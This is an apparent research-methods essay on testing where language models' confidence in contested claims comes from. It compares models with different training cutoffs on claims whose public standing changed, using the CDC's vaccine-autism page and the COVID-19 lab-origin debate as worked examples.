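# Using Changes in Public Controversy to Test Where a Language Model's Confidence Comes From

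## The question and the competing explanations

A language model is a computer program that produces text by predicting, piece by piece, what comes next. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on language models, and anyone can ask one how likely a disputed claim is to be true. For example, someone could ask two Anthropic models how likely it is that the virus behind COVID-19 reached humans through a laboratory accident. According to Anthropic's *How up-to-date is Claude's training data?*, Claude Opus 3 learned from data up to August 2023 and Claude Fable 5 from data up to January 2026. Suppose the older model estimates the probability at 25% and the newer one at 40% (both figures are invented).

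The two answers could differ because people wrote more in the claim's favor during the 29 months between the two dates, because new evidence came out, or because Anthropic changed how it trains its models to talk about disputed subjects. In the last case, the difference would have little to do with the virus. Identical answers would also need explaining, since a company can train the same cautious reply into every model it releases. The public standing of some claims has changed within a few years, and comparing models from before and after such a change is one way to find out where a model's confidence comes from.

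### From text to confidence

Developers start with a training corpus, the body of text from which a model first learns to predict words. For Claude Fable 5, Anthropic (2026) describes a mix of public information from the internet, public and private datasets, and synthetic data generated by other models. The data cutoff is the date after which, according to the developer, no text entered the corpus. A model's knowledge can thin out before that date, and researchers can treat the point where this happens as its effective cutoff. For Claude Haiku 4.5, whose training data run to July 2025, Anthropic's product page *Claude Fable 5.1* (2026) gives February 2025 as the limit of reliable knowledge.

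In training, the model assigns a probability to every token (a word or piece of a word) that might come next in a passage from the corpus. The training program then adjusts the model's parameters, its internal numbers, so that the token that really came next gets a higher probability. Izzo (2026), in *Tracing LLM Behavior to the Training Data with Empirical Next-Token Distributions*, sets out what perfect success at this would look like. A model able to represent any pattern at all would end up copying frequencies:

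$$p(\text{next token} \mid \text{context}) = \frac{\text{times the token follows that context in the corpus}}{\text{times the context appears in the corpus}}$$

If the words "the virus came from a" appeared 1,000 times and "laboratory" followed in 300 of them, the ideal model would give "laboratory" a probability of 30%, whether or not the virus actually came from one.

Real models only partly behave this way. Izzo compared the Pythia models, a public family with 70 million to 12 billion parameters, with counts from their training corpus. The two agreed almost perfectly on 20% of a sample of strings of varied length and frequency, but differed widely in a long tail of cases. The models did badly on frequent contexts with many common continuations, which a public dispute is likely to produce. Passages of even 20 tokens also seldom recur word for word, so a model has to generalize across the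 thousands of wordings in which people argue about a claim. The natural measure is therefore the text mix, meaning the shares of documents on the claim that support it, oppose it or take no side. Only an experiment can settle whether confidence in a claim follows those shares, as the ideal model's token probabilities follow counts.

This stage produces a base model, which does little besides continue text. Post-training on example answers and on ratings or rewards turns it into an assistant. Anthropic aimed to make Claude Fable 5 an assistant whose behavior fits the values in a document the company calls Claude's constitution.

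Confidence can mean the number or phrase a model gives when asked how sure it is (stated confidence), or the token probability it assigns to, say, "true" over "false" after a claim. A model is well calibrated if the answers it gives with 70% confidence are right 70% of the time. In *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) put each question to a model many times, grouped the answers by meaning, and took the share of the largest group as the model's confidence. Base models were well calibrated when they answered in a word or a sentence, without being trained for it. Instruction-tuning with reinforcement learning, a common kind of post-training, broke this calibration. They suggest that base models are well calibrated because an overconfident model could improve its predictions with a simple adjustment, which training would normally find.

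Those questions had answer keys, but nobody can grade an answer about an unsettled claim. Strictly speaking, the argument implies only that the model will match its training text, which means matching the truth where most of that text is right.

### Disputed claims and weakly supported claims

Contested status is how far people publicly dispute a claim at a given date, and evidential strength is how well the evidence available at that date supports it. The two can differ. Many people dispute human evolution despite overwhelming evidence for it, while an untested folk remedy can go unchallenged because nobody has investigated it.

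Disagreement among specialists is also distinct from public controversy. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate research, grades its confidence in a statement by the quantity and quality of the evidence and by agreement among experts, as Lacombe, Wu and Dilworth explain in *CLIMATEX* (2023). Neither criterion measures how much the public disagrees. A count of papers does not measure evidence either. *Can LLMs extract scientific consensus?* (2026) traces how an early dominant theory of high-temperature superconductivity gave way to several competing ones, with the caveat that citation patterns need not reflect scientific truth.

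Asking one model about a hundred claims on a single day, then comparing its confidence on the disputed and undisputed ones, would not reliably show where that confidence comes from. The model would probably be less confident about the disputed claims, but those often have weaker evidence too, which is partly why people dispute them. Controversy and weak evidence are therefore confounded, meaning that either could explain the lower confidence.

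In June 2023, Lacombe and colleagues asked three models to guess the IPCC's confidence grade for 300 climate statements. The models were about twice as good at telling the grades apart in a report published before GPT-3.5-turbo's training cutoff as in two reports published after it. The difference looks like recall of training text, but the reports also covered different topics. The earlier one covered the physical science of climate change, and the later ones covered its impacts and ways to limit it. Lacombe and colleagues acknowledge that the models' exposure to the literature on each topic could account for some of the difference.

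A researcher could partly address this problem by asking experts to rate the evidence and adjusting for their ratings. However, ratings are rough, and the researcher would attribute whatever they miss about the evidence to the controversy. Choosing claims that are well supported but fiercely disputed helps more. Few such claims exist, though, and they are probably the ones on which developers take the most care over what their assistants say.

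### What following one claim adds

Tracking a single claim across models with different cutoffs keeps the subject and the wording fixed. The laboratory-origin claim is as technical in 2026 as it was in 2020, and it uses the same vocabulary. The text about it has changed, and the evidence and the models' post-training may have changed too.

News coverage sometimes adds text to a corpus while giving outsiders almost no new evidence. When Fortune (2023) covered the US Energy Department's assessment of the origin of COVID-19, the department had not published its report, other agencies disagreed, and many scientists still thought an animal source was most likely.

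The evidence for a claim and the mix of text about it usually change together. A large trial produces a result, then papers, news stories and revised guidelines follow, and a model that tracks any of these will shift in the same direction. Following the claim over time does not remove this problem, but the difference in speed helps. Evidence can change in a day, while a corpus changes more slowly because it normally keeps its old documents as new ones are added. Suppose a corpus held 1,000 documents on a claim at the end of 2020, 10% of them in support, and then gained 500 a year for two years, 60% in support. At the end of 2022 current opinion would favor the claim, but only 700 of the 2,000 documents, or 35%, would support it, so a model that followed the text mix would still lean against it.

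Besides their training text, the two models may differ in size, architecture and post-training. When they come from different companies, the effect of the training cutoff is almost impossible to separate from that of their other differences, as *Same Text, Different Numbers* (2026) points out in a study of how models rate company earnings calls.

### Three explanations and their predictions

**Confidence follows the mix of training text.** This is the simplest reading of next-word prediction, and *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training* (Krestnikov, 2026) gives it some experimental support. Krestnikov trained small models from scratch on mathematics problems that each appeared with a correct and an incorrect solution. In all but one set-up, the models showed no preference for the correct solution when the errors all came from one consistent false rule and both kinds of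 solution were equally frequent. When the false rule supplied 60% of the solutions, the models preferred it in 72% of the pairs tested, and at 80% they preferred it in 90%. If this explanation is right, a model's confidence in a claim should rise with the share of documents that support it, regardless of why people wrote them.

**Confidence follows the evidence.** A program trained to predict text could do this because text contains data and arguments as well as conclusions, and true statements tend to fit together better than scattered mistakes do. Krestnikov's experiments show a modest effect of this kind. When the errors were random, his 86-million-parameter models gave the correct solution 59% of the probability, compared with the 50% expected from copying frequencies. A mistaken public consensus is probably more like the consistent false rule than like random error, which counts against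 this explanation for the claims that matter here. However, Krestnikov makes no claims about commercial models, which, unlike his, can work through an argument before they answer. If the explanation is right, confidence should change when the evidence does, but not in response to a burst of opinion without new evidence.

**Post-training keeps confidence constant.** Developers publish rules for how their assistants should treat disputed subjects, and training on such rules could make successive models give the same guarded answer. The assistant's confidence would then stay flat as the training cutoff advanced and jump only when the developer changed the post-training. The base model's confidence could still change, so comparing the base model with the assistant is the most direct check.

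The table supposes that each change favors the claim.

| Explanation | Text shifts, evidence does not | Evidence shifts, text lags | Both shift together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follows the text mix | Confidence rises | Little change until the text catches up | Confidence rises |
| Follows the evidence | No change | Confidence rises | Confidence rises |
| Held in place by post-training | No change in the assistant; the base model may move | No change in the assistant; the base model may move | No change in the assistant; the base model may move |

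The last column is the most common case but the least useful, because it cannot separate the effect of text from the effect of evidence. Claims for which the text changed without new evidence can separate the two. But if the model's confidence stays the same on such a claim, either the model follows evidence or post-training has fixed its confidence. Distinguishing between these explanations requires testing a base model or using a claim for which the evidence changed.

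I would be surprised if only one of these explanations were true. If a base model's confidence in a claim rises from 20% to 40% because its training text changed, and post-training pulls confidence in every disputed claim halfway toward 50%, the assistant's confidence would rise from 35% to 45%. Someone who saw only the assistant would conclude that the text had half its actual influence. The mixture could also vary by claim, with post-training having more influence on a political subject and text having more on an obscure medical one.

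### Studies of the parts

As of early December 2026, no published study appears to have done the full test. It would ask a series of models with successive training cutoffs about the same changed claims, measure the text mix and the evidence separately, and compare base models with assistants. Several studies have done parts of it, mostly in medicine, where changes of view can be dated from official reviews and guidelines.

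The closest study is *Facts Fade Fast*, by Vladika, Dhaini and Matthes (2025). They found 512 medical questions on which systematic reviews (structured surveys of all the research on a question) had changed their verdict, and asked eight models whether the evidence supported the proposition, refuted it or was insufficient. The models gave the outdated verdict in 32% to 41% of answers. In the open training corpus of one model, OLMo 2, older reviews appeared more often than newer ones, as the text-mix explanation requires. But the study did not measure confidence, and Vladika and colleagues put every model's cutoff in 2023, so there was no series of cutoffs to compare.

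In *Large Language Models Lack Temporal Awareness of Medical Knowledge* (2026), Guan, Jin and colleagues wrote 721 questions based on changes in clinical guidelines. GPT-5 chose the current recommendation in 71% of its answers and the superseded one in 15%. Across models, accuracy fell gradually as the guidelines became more recent, with no sharp drop at the training cutoff. Guan and colleagues suggest that this is because newer guidance is rarer in the training text. That is plausible, but guidelines from different years also cover different diseases and treatments, so date is again confounded with topic.

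Other work gives a model new evidence without retraining it. Zeng, Zhan and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models show systematic failures in incorporating evolving medical knowledge*, supplied revised guidance in the prompt. One small model, Qwen3-4B, recognized the revision in 90.8% of responses but fully incorporated it in 58.5%. So a model does not always fully use the evidence in its prompt when it answers, though it is hard to infer from this what the same model would learn from a training corpus.

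*What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?* (2025) compared versions of the OLMo 3 model from before and after post-training and found that their political stances leaned the same way and differed only in strength. A stance on policy is not a degree of belief in a factual claim, but the result is a reason not to assume that post-training overwrites everything the model learned earlier.

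*Robustness of Chatbot LLM Judgments of Presidential Actions and Hypothetical Reforms* (2026) also contains an accidental experiment. It put the same questions to chatbots daily and, for proposed reforms, collected separate ratings of confidence and contestedness. On several days Claude Sonnet 5 reported a cutoff of August 2026 instead of January 2026, and its responses changed on exactly those days. Newer text may have caused the change, or a different model may have been answering.

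## Choosing claims whose standing has changed

A tester needs some claims whose evidence or public discussion changed between the data cutoffs of the models being compared, and others for which neither changed. For each claim, the tester rates the evidence at an earlier and a later date, using systematic reviews or specialists' judgment, and estimates what share of the text about the claim supported it at each date. The specialists should not see these estimates, because knowing how controversial a claim is could bias their judgment. The tester then uses the ratings and estimates to sort the claims into four kinds.

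### Four kinds of claim

In a joint change, the evidence and the text moved together. When a randomized trial overturns a medical practice, the result is usually a joint change. For example, doctors used to prescribe beta-blockers, which slow the heart, to most patients after a heart attack. Randomized trials have since tested the drugs in patients whose hearts still pump normally, and *Stale-Document Poisoning* (Ahmed, Galke Poech and Röttger, 2026) lists routine use in these patients among standard recommendations later withdrawn or narrowed. Such cases can't show whether a model follows the evidence or the text, but they help check the method. If confidence stays the same on all the joint changes, the test is unlikely to detect anything subtler.

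In a text-led change, public writing about a claim changes while the evidence hardly does. For example, an agency may reword its advice, or a politician may take up an old theory.

In an evidence-led change, the evidence has changed but most public text still reflects the old view. Retractions can produce such cases. Paul, Patwardhan and Cohan (2026), in *Can Scientific Claims Be Removed from Large Language Models?*, collected 141 claims from 91 papers that journals retracted after 2024 and that are in Dolma, an open training corpus. Each retraction removed some of the support for the paper's claims, but the paper stayed in the corpus.

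Claims serve as controls if neither the evidence nor the text about them changed. They show how much confidence changes from one model to the next for reasons unrelated to any particular claim.

Text-led changes are the most informative. Evidence-led changes could in principle separate the effects of text and evidence just as well, but a model learns about evidence only through text. If its confidence in a claim from a retracted paper stays high, the retraction may have had no effect on it or may not have been in its training text. A text-led change avoids this problem because the older evidence was already in both models' training text. If the newer model is more confident in the claim, and confidence in the control claims has not changed, the extra text is the most likely reason.

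A model whose confidence shifts with a text-led change may not be counting documents. When a health agency changes its position, a reader who cannot check the studies might reasonably give the agency's word some weight, and a model might do the same. Comparing text-led changes that began with an official body to those that began in the news or on social media is one way to tell. A model that follows the text mix should respond about equally to the same number of documents from either origin, while one that gives official sources more weight should respond more to the official statements.

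### An example: the CDC's page on vaccines and autism

On November 19, 2025, the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) replaced its web page on vaccines and autism, according to FactCheck.org's article *Revised CDC Website About Autism and Vaccines Is Not Evidence-Based*. The CDC had written on the old page, which Science Feedback quotes, that studies had shown no link between vaccines and autism. On the new page, it wrote that "vaccines do not cause autism" was "not an evidence-based claim" because studies had not ruled out the possibility that infant vaccines cause autism. It added that health authorities had ignored studies supporting a link.

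In July 2026 Senator Bill Cassidy, who chaired the Senate's health committee, was withholding support for the nominee to lead the CDC. The health department then edited the page again, and it now carries a note that scientists have not identified the root causes of autism (Owermohle, 2026, *Vote on CDC nominee clinched with change to CDC's website on vaccines*). Mother Jones' *It Looks Like Sen. Bill Cassidy Is Hurting Public Health Again* (2026) reported that the central claim stayed. A week later Cassidy said that talks about the page were continuing (Owermohle, 2026, *White House nominee for CDC director advances to full Senate vote*).

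A copy of the CDC's *Autism and Vaccines* from September 5, 2026 still has the November claim as its first key point. It also keeps the heading "Vaccines do not cause Autism", with an asterisk leading to the July note. CBS News described the same asterisk and claim in a late 2026 report, *RFK Jr.'s rhetoric and the expanding measles outbreak*. Since the wording could change again, a tester should save a dated copy of each version and record which ones could have been in a given model's training data.

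The evidence changed little over this period. Eight days after the rewording, a World Health Organization (WHO) committee examined 31 studies published between 2010 and August 2025 and again found no causal link, according to UN News' *WHO expert group reaffirms no link between vaccines and autism* (2025). It had reached the same conclusion several times between 2002 and 2012, according to the WHO's *Vaccines, Thimerosal and Autism Spectrum Disorder, evidence review 2010-2025* (2025).

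Seitz and Armour (2026) reported in *Kennedy's Quiet Hunt for Autism Culprits Stalls as Trump Orders Baseless Changes* that, as of August 2026, research ordered by health secretary Robert F. Kennedy Jr. had yet to produce evidence of a link. In October, *Study of 2.5 million children finds no link* (Dolan, 2026) described a study of health records that found no evidence that the measles, mumps and rubella (MMR) vaccine raises the risk of an autism diagnosis. The official wording moved toward a link while the evidence, if anything, moved slightly away from one, so a model that became more confident in the link would be going against the evidence.

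It is less clear how far the text mix moved. Many articles repeated the CDC's new wording in order to reject it, so a simple search for the phrase would count rebuttals as support. Public opinion did not follow the agency. IBTimes Australia's *Most Americans Reject Vaccine-Autism Link, New Poll Finds* (2026) covers a University of Pennsylvania survey of 1,904 US adults from August 2026. In the survey, 13% said that childhood vaccines cause autism and 68% said that this was false, statistically unchanged since 2022. When asked to choose between the CDC's new wording and a statement by pediatricians that studies have repeatedly found no credible link, 18% preferred the CDC's wording and 55% preferred the pediatricians' statement. A tester therefore has to judge the stance of each document before treating this as a text-led change.

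The change may also be small compared with what people had already written. Suppose a corpus held 100,000 documents on the subject, 10% of them supporting a link, and then gained 10,000 more, 40% of them in support. The supporting share would rise to only 12.7%, so even a model whose confidence followed that share exactly would move by less than three percentage points. Claude Fable 5's training data runs up to January 2026, so it could include only about ten weeks of text written after the rewording. This claim would work better with models that have later cutoffs, and when the tester averages its results with those of other text-led changes.

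### Fixing the exact proposition

The CDC's page also shows how easily the subject of a claim can shift. It discusses the MMR vaccine separately from the vaccines babies receive in their first months, such as those against diphtheria, tetanus and whooping cough. For MMR, it acknowledges that major reviews found strong evidence of no association with autism, but then criticizes the underlying studies. For the infant vaccines, it argues that no study shows they do not cause autism, and it cites a 2012 Institute of Medicine review that found too little evidence to decide either way about the diphtheria, tetanus and whooping cough vaccine.

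Someone could therefore ask a model about at least three different propositions:

- The MMR vaccine causes autism in some children.
- Vaccines given in the first year of life cause autism in some children.
- Studies have not ruled out that vaccines cause autism.

A model could give the first wording a probability of 1% and the third 50% without contradicting itself, since failing to rule something out is very different from showing that it happens. A tester who used the first wording with the older model and the third with the newer one would find a large change that had nothing to do with training text. The MMR proposition has the strongest body of evidence, while the CDC's rewording bears most directly on the infant vaccines. It makes sense to include both and rate the evidence and text for each separately.

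A good proposition names the cause, the outcome and the people it applies to. It leaves out words like "currently" and does not mention who holds the view. For example, "The CDC states that vaccines do not cause autism" became harder to call true in November 2025 because the agency's position changed, which has no bearing on whether vaccines cause autism. It is still worth asking separately about the agency's position, because the answers show whether a model was trained on text about the change.

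Recommendations need to be restated as factual claims. "Doctors should prescribe beta-blockers after a heart attack" could lose support because of cost or side effects, while the truth of "Beta-blockers reduce deaths after a heart attack in patients whose hearts still pump normally" depends only on whether the drugs prevent deaths in those patients.

Zeng and colleagues applied five checks to guideline revisions, and the same checks would work for other claims. The earlier source had to support the old recommendation, and the later source had to support the new one. Both had to concern the same or a directly comparable clinical question. The recommendation had to have changed in meaning, and the change had to matter clinically rather than just stylistically. Of 1,849 candidates, 1,709 passed.

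Each proposition also needs several wordings with the same meaning, because training can change a model's answers to one wording and barely affect its answers to others. Paul and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter OLMo 3 model on one set of questions to try to make it unlearn the claims from retracted papers. With one method, the share of exactly correct answers fell from 88% to 45% on those questions, but only from 85% to 78% on a second set about the same claims. A developer's post-training could have similarly narrow effects, and a tester who used only one wording might mistake them for a change in the model's overall confidence in the claim.

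### Choosing control claims

Newer models differ from older ones in many ways that affect every answer. Suppose confidence in a changed claim rises by six points, while confidence in its controls rises by four points on average. Only the remaining two points could be due to changes in the text or evidence about that claim.

This subtraction works only if the changed claim would have moved by the same amount as the controls without the change in its standing. The controls should come from the same broad subject as the changed claim, because developers may train their assistants to be more careful about medicine than about history. They should also have a similar amount of text written about them. Models are usually more accurate on subjects that people write about often, and a hundred new documents make less difference to a claim that a million documents already discuss.

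Starting confidence also matters because a newer model may hedge more. If it does, its estimates will tend to move toward 50%, so a claim that started at 5% will rise and one that started at 95% will fall. A control that also started near 5% should show the same rise, so subtracting the control's change from the claim's removes the effect. Including both claims that lost public support and claims that gained it also helps protect against a general drift in one direction.

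The claim closest in subject is not always the best control. Claims about other harms of vaccines resemble the autism claim, but the political dispute over childhood vaccination widened during the same period. Seitz and Armour describe a presidential order in August 2026 to change childhood vaccinations. Text about those other alleged harms has therefore probably changed too. An old claim about children's health outside the dispute, such as the claim that sugar makes children hyperactive, might be a safer control if a count of documents confirms that discussion of it has been stable.

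### Avoiding selection in hindsight

Anyone who picks changed claims from memory will start with famous reversals, such as the laboratory-origin hypothesis for COVID-19 or official advice on dietary fat. These are worth testing, but a sample of only famous reversals would be misleading. They produce articles about the reversal itself, so a model can learn how opinion changed as well as the arguments on each side. People also tend to forget claims that attracted a burst of attention and then faded, which could be some of the best text-led changes.

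It is better to set a rule for choosing claims before questioning any model. The tester could take every claim on which an agency reworded its public advice between two dates, or draw a random sample from an existing list. The tester then sorts the claims into the four kinds, chooses the controls and fixes the list. Claims on which the models behave unexpectedly have to stay in, because dropping them would bias the result toward the explanation the tester favors.

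### Existing collections of changed claims

Several research groups have compiled lists a tester could sample from. Ahmed and colleagues assembled 317 dated reversals: 87 in medicine, 100 in law, 60 in software and 70 in the policies of online platforms. Each has a question, the current answer, the superseded answer and official sources. The medical items are the most useful here. Legal items are less suitable because when the US Supreme Court overrules a precedent, the ruling itself makes the old legal statement wrong, so there is no separate evidence that could change before or after public opinion does.

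Ahmed and colleagues tested 12 models on medical reversals without giving them any documents. On 33 reversals that had been settled for years, 11 models answered at least 94% of questions correctly and the other answered 88% correctly. On recent reversals, accuracy was 61% for Qwen2.5-7B, 64% for Llama-3.1-8B, 76% for GPT-4o and 87% for Claude Opus 4.5, and no model exceeded 90%. These results are consistent with models needing time, or enough new text, to learn that advice has changed. But the two sets contained different questions, and Ahmed and colleagues accept that the recent ones may simply be harder, a problem that matched controls would address. The study also did not measure how confident the models were.

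The study's main experiment tested retrieval, in which a system looks up documents and adds them to the prompt. Given one outdated document, Llama-3.1-8B changed 30% of the answers it had previously got right, and Qwen2.5-7B changed 37%. When the prompt also included an instruction to follow the document, the figures rose to 66% and 75%. Newer models are vulnerable too. GPT-5.5 changed 74 of 83 correct medical answers when given an outdated document. Anyone testing what a model learned in training therefore has to turn off web search and keep documents out of the prompt.

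Comparing models with different cutoffs looks more reliable than asking one recent model to answer as if it were an earlier year. Ahmed and colleagues showed models the same old document with a date either before or after its advice had lapsed. The two largest models switched from the old answer to the new one on only 6 and 7 of 50 reversals. When the prompt stated when the advice had stopped applying, they each switched on at least 47 of the 50. Models given only a date may not infer what was accepted at the time.

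The largest collection is ChronoEvo, a set of 1,709 revisions that Zeng and colleagues extracted from successive versions of clinical guidelines. They distinguish recognizing a revision from fully incorporating it. In an invented example, a guideline lowers the starting age for a screening test from 50 to 45, but only for people with a family history of the disease. A model that recommends starting at 45 has recognized the direction of the change. To incorporate it fully, the model must also include the family history condition.

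All 14 models that Zeng and colleagues tested recognized more revisions than they fully incorporated. The best, GPT-5.6 Sol, recognized 98.0% and fully incorporated 77.9%. Two physicians who reviewed 300 responses from the smaller Qwen3-4B also found a gap, and judged 61 of the 144 incomplete answers clinically wrong rather than just missing detail.

We can learn little from these figures about what training taught the models, because the prompts contained the new evidence. A model that had never seen the revision in training could have copied it from the prompt, and one that knew it well could have left out a condition when summarizing. Ahmed and colleagues' results show how strongly a supplied document can affect answers. Given the current guidance, Qwen2.5-7B corrected 35 of the 36 medical answers it had not got right unaided. The right condition for testing what a model learned in training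 is closed-book, in which the model sees only the clinical question. Zeng and colleagues included such a condition, but their recognition and incorporation rates come from the prompts with the new evidence.

Not every ChronoEvo item suits the test. The largest group, 541 additions, has no earlier recommendations to compare with the new ones. The 73 replacements and 75 removals are easier to turn into propositions that lost support. Another 149 items changed the strength or certainty of a recommendation, and some of these may directly record a change in the strength of the evidence. Zeng and colleagues used GPT-5 to extract and verify the revisions and to grade most of the answers, so specialists should check a sample, particularly if GPT-5 is one of the models being compared.

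| Collection | Changed items | Likely use |
|---|---|---|
| Ahmed and colleagues | 317 reversals, 87 of them medical | Joint changes |
| Zeng and colleagues (ChronoEvo) | 1,709 guideline revisions | Joint changes; evidence-led changes where a revision got little coverage |
| Vladika and colleagues | 512 medical questions on which reviews changed their verdict | Evidence-led and joint changes |
| Guan and colleagues | 721 questions based on guideline changes | Joint changes |
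| Paul and colleagues | 141 claims from 91 retracted papers | Evidence-led changes |

None of these collections is a ready source of text-led changes, since each starts from new evidence, a new rule or a retraction. A tester would have to find such changes separately, for instance by comparing archived versions of health agencies' pages and checking each rewording against the latest systematic review. Small edits can be misleading. Science Feedback describes an earlier episode in which the CDC removed the sentence "Vaccines do not cause autism" from its page and activists announced that the agency had given in. A statement that there was no link remained on the page, and the CDC later restored the original wording.

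## Example: the laboratory-origin hypothesis for COVID-19

In 2020, most public discussion of a laboratory origin for COVID-19 dismissed the idea. By 2025, the CIA considered it more likely than a natural origin, and the White House presented it as fact. Over the same years, most of the prominent new scientific studies pointed toward an animal origin. A model should therefore have become more confident in a laboratory origin if its confidence depends on the mix of opinions in its training text, and less confident if it depends on the evidence. But specialists disagree about the evidence, and "laboratory origin" covers several claims that a tester needs to separate first.

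### Separating the propositions

Public debate tends to merge two questions: whether anyone altered the virus, and how it first infected a person. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which coordinates the US intelligence agencies, treats them separately. A tester can do the same with five propositions:

- Someone developed the virus that causes COVID-19 as a biological weapon.
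- Researchers genetically engineered the virus.
- The first human infection came from an accident during research, including fieldwork.
- The first human infection came from an animal at the Huanan Seafood Market in Wuhan.
- The first human infection came from an animal somewhere else, with no research involved.

The last three are rival accounts of the first infection, so a model's probabilities for them should add up to about 100%. The first two are compatible with the third, since an engineered virus could escape by accident.

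The question put to a model should spell out what counts as a research accident, because the category is broader than the phrase "lab leak" suggests. ODNI's *Updated Assessment on COVID-19 Origins* (2021) counts an infection caught while collecting animal samples for research as a laboratory-associated incident, even though it could happen in a bat cave far from any laboratory. It also distinguishes engineering from laboratory adaptation, in which a virus evolves as researchers pass it repeatedly through cells or animals.

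According to ODNI (2023), all the agencies rejected the claim that the virus was developed as a weapon, and almost all rejected the claim that it was genetically engineered, but they were divided over whether the pandemic began with a laboratory accident.

A model can make the same distinction. For its page *Was Covid-19 created in a lab?*, the AI company Opper put that question to six models, and all six voted "No". But GPT-5.4 distinguished the claim that the virus leaked from the claim that it was created, and Claude Opus 4.6 described an accidental leak of a natural virus as an open question. Recording the result as six votes against a laboratory origin would misrepresent at least those two answers.

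### The scientific evidence

The early evidence came mainly from the virus's genome. *The proximal origin of SARS-CoV-2* (Kristian Andersen and colleagues, March 2020) compared it with the genomes of related viruses. Science Feedback's *Did the CIA conclude that SARS-CoV-2 came from a Chinese lab?* cites this paper for the early conclusion that the virus most likely passed naturally from animals to people. A genome is better evidence about engineering than about accidents, because a researcher can be infected by an unaltered virus. It is not conclusive about engineering either. ODNI noted in 2021 that a student at the Wuhan Institute of Virology, the laboratory at the center of the debate, had shown in 2017 that a standard technique left no trace of genetic modification in SARS-like viruses.

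Two 2022 studies in *Science* drew attention back to the Huanan market. One mapped the earliest known cases and found them centered on the market. The other used early genomes to argue that the virus had jumped from animals to people at least twice. Michael Worobey, an evolutionary biologist who worked on the studies, estimated a 1 in 10,000 chance that such a cluster would form by coincidence after a laboratory leak, according to Michigan Public's *Animal spillover?* (2026).

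One objection is that Chinese officials included a link to the market in their early definition of a case, so doctors may have been more likely to find patients connected with it. Worobey's team found that patients with no known link to the market also tended to live near it. That weakens the objection, though doctors may also have searched harder in the surrounding neighborhoods.

In 2024 Worobey, the virologist Angela Rasmussen and others reported in *Cell* that the virus and animals able to catch it had been together in one part of the market. Nobody has found an infected animal from the market. In June 2025, after three years' work, a 27-member WHO advisory group concluded that spillover from animals was the best supported hypothesis. The group said the origin would remain inconclusive without more data, and that it had not received much of the information it needed to assess a laboratory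 leak.

Scientists who think a research accident is more likely give more weight to other facts. Wuhan is more than 1,000 kilometers from the region where the virus's closest known relatives live, and it has a major coronavirus laboratory. ODNI reported in 2023 that by January 2019 researchers there were experimenting on SARS-like coronaviruses under moderate containment, despite warnings of the danger. However, U.S. intelligence agencies had no indication that the laboratory had held the virus or a close ancestor of it before the pandemic.

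Weissman (2026), in *Bayesian Comparison of Covid Origins Hypotheses*, quantifies one version of the accident hypothesis, in which the virus came from research like that proposed in DEFUSE. DEFUSE was a 2018 grant proposal by the Wuhan institute and its partners to build hybrids of SARS-like viruses. The funder turned it down, but Weissman thinks similar work probably went ahead. He estimates a 1 in 140 chance that such work would start an outbreak in a given year, and a 1 in 20 chance of a natural outbreak, based on one known natural epidemic of this kind of virus in about 20 years. The odds of a research origin against a natural one are therefore about 1 to 7, before considering where the pandemic began.

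He then puts the chance of a first outbreak in Wuhan at 80% if the virus came from this research and 1% if it came from nature, which multiplies the odds by 80:

$$\frac{1}{7} \times 80 \approx 11$$

That makes a research-related origin about 11 times as likely as a natural one, or 5 times as likely after Weissman allows for uncertainty about the starting odds. He then multiplies the odds by at least 3.5 because nobody has found a host animal, even though Chinese authorities reported testing more than 80,000 samples.

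The result depends heavily on rough guesses. Weissman puts the chance that the research would produce a highly transmissible virus at 10% and calls this the main uncertainty in his starting odds. At 1%, the figure of 11 would fall to about 1.1, close to an even chance. Weissman does not list the map of early cases, which Worobey finds striking, among the important observations. He argues that the market is a less likely starting point than other natural routes, so evidence against the market is not necessarily evidence for a laboratory.

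Two well-informed specialists could therefore rate the same evidence very differently. A tester should recruit raters from both camps and report their ratings separately, because an average could hide the disagreement.

### Official positions and public opinion

The hypothesis had a bad start. On January 31, 2020, a preprint reported "uncanny" similarities between the new virus and HIV. A molecular biologist with more than 200,000 Twitter followers shared it as a hint that someone had designed the virus, and a *New York Times* columnist passed it on within two hours. The preprint's authors withdrew it three days later. *"Thought I'd Share First" and Other Conspiracy Theory Tweets* (2020), a study of conspiracy theories, describes these events under the heading "Laboratory Origins".

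A year later, in February 2021, *An open debate on SARS-CoV-2's proximal origin is long overdue* still described a natural origin as the near-consensus and a laboratory leak as "widely dismissed", although few papers had used data to argue against a leak. That month, Facebook began removing posts claiming that the virus was man-made, a rule it dropped in late May. As worded, the rule did not cover posts claiming that a natural virus had escaped in a laboratory accident.

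Public opinion also changed before the main market studies appeared. In March 2020, 29% of US adults told the Pew Research Center that the virus had most likely been made in a laboratory. In a Politico and Harvard poll in the summer of 2021, 52% thought it had leaked from one. The questions differ, so the figures do not measure the same belief.

Analysts at the US Defense Intelligence Agency were privately considering laboratory scenarios by March 2020, according to U.S. Right to Know's *Newly declassified 2020 intelligence assessment found Wuhan lab's conditions were ripe* (2026). The article, from a campaign group that obtains government records, also describes a Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory report dated May 27, 2020 that was not released for years. A model with a 2020 cutoff could not have learned from such documents, so a tester should date them by when they became public.

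The agencies' published positions changed slowly. In the table, the National Intelligence Council is the body that coordinates joint assessments.

| View of the first infection | August 2021 | June 2023 | January 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural contact with an animal | Four agencies and the Council, all with low confidence | Four agencies and the Council | Four agencies and the Council |
| Laboratory or research incident | FBI, moderate confidence | FBI, moderate; Energy Department, low | FBI, moderate; Energy Department, low; CIA, low |
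| No position | Three agencies | CIA and one other | Apparently one agency |

The 2021 assessment did not name the FBI. Hart's *The Lab-Leak Memos*, a newsletter article sympathetic to a laboratory origin, gives the FBI's confidence as moderate since 2021 and the Energy Department's as low. The January 2025 positions come from a redacted Council memo that ODNI (2026) released after a lawsuit. U.S. Right to Know's *Newly released U.S. intelligence memo reveals plans for independent COVID origins study* (2026) notes that two agencies, whose names are blacked out, had changed their confidence in some judgments because of new reporting.

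A tester should not convert these confidence levels into probabilities. An agency with low confidence in a laboratory origin thinks that it is the more likely explanation but has little evidence for it, so a figure such as 30% would misrepresent the agency's view.

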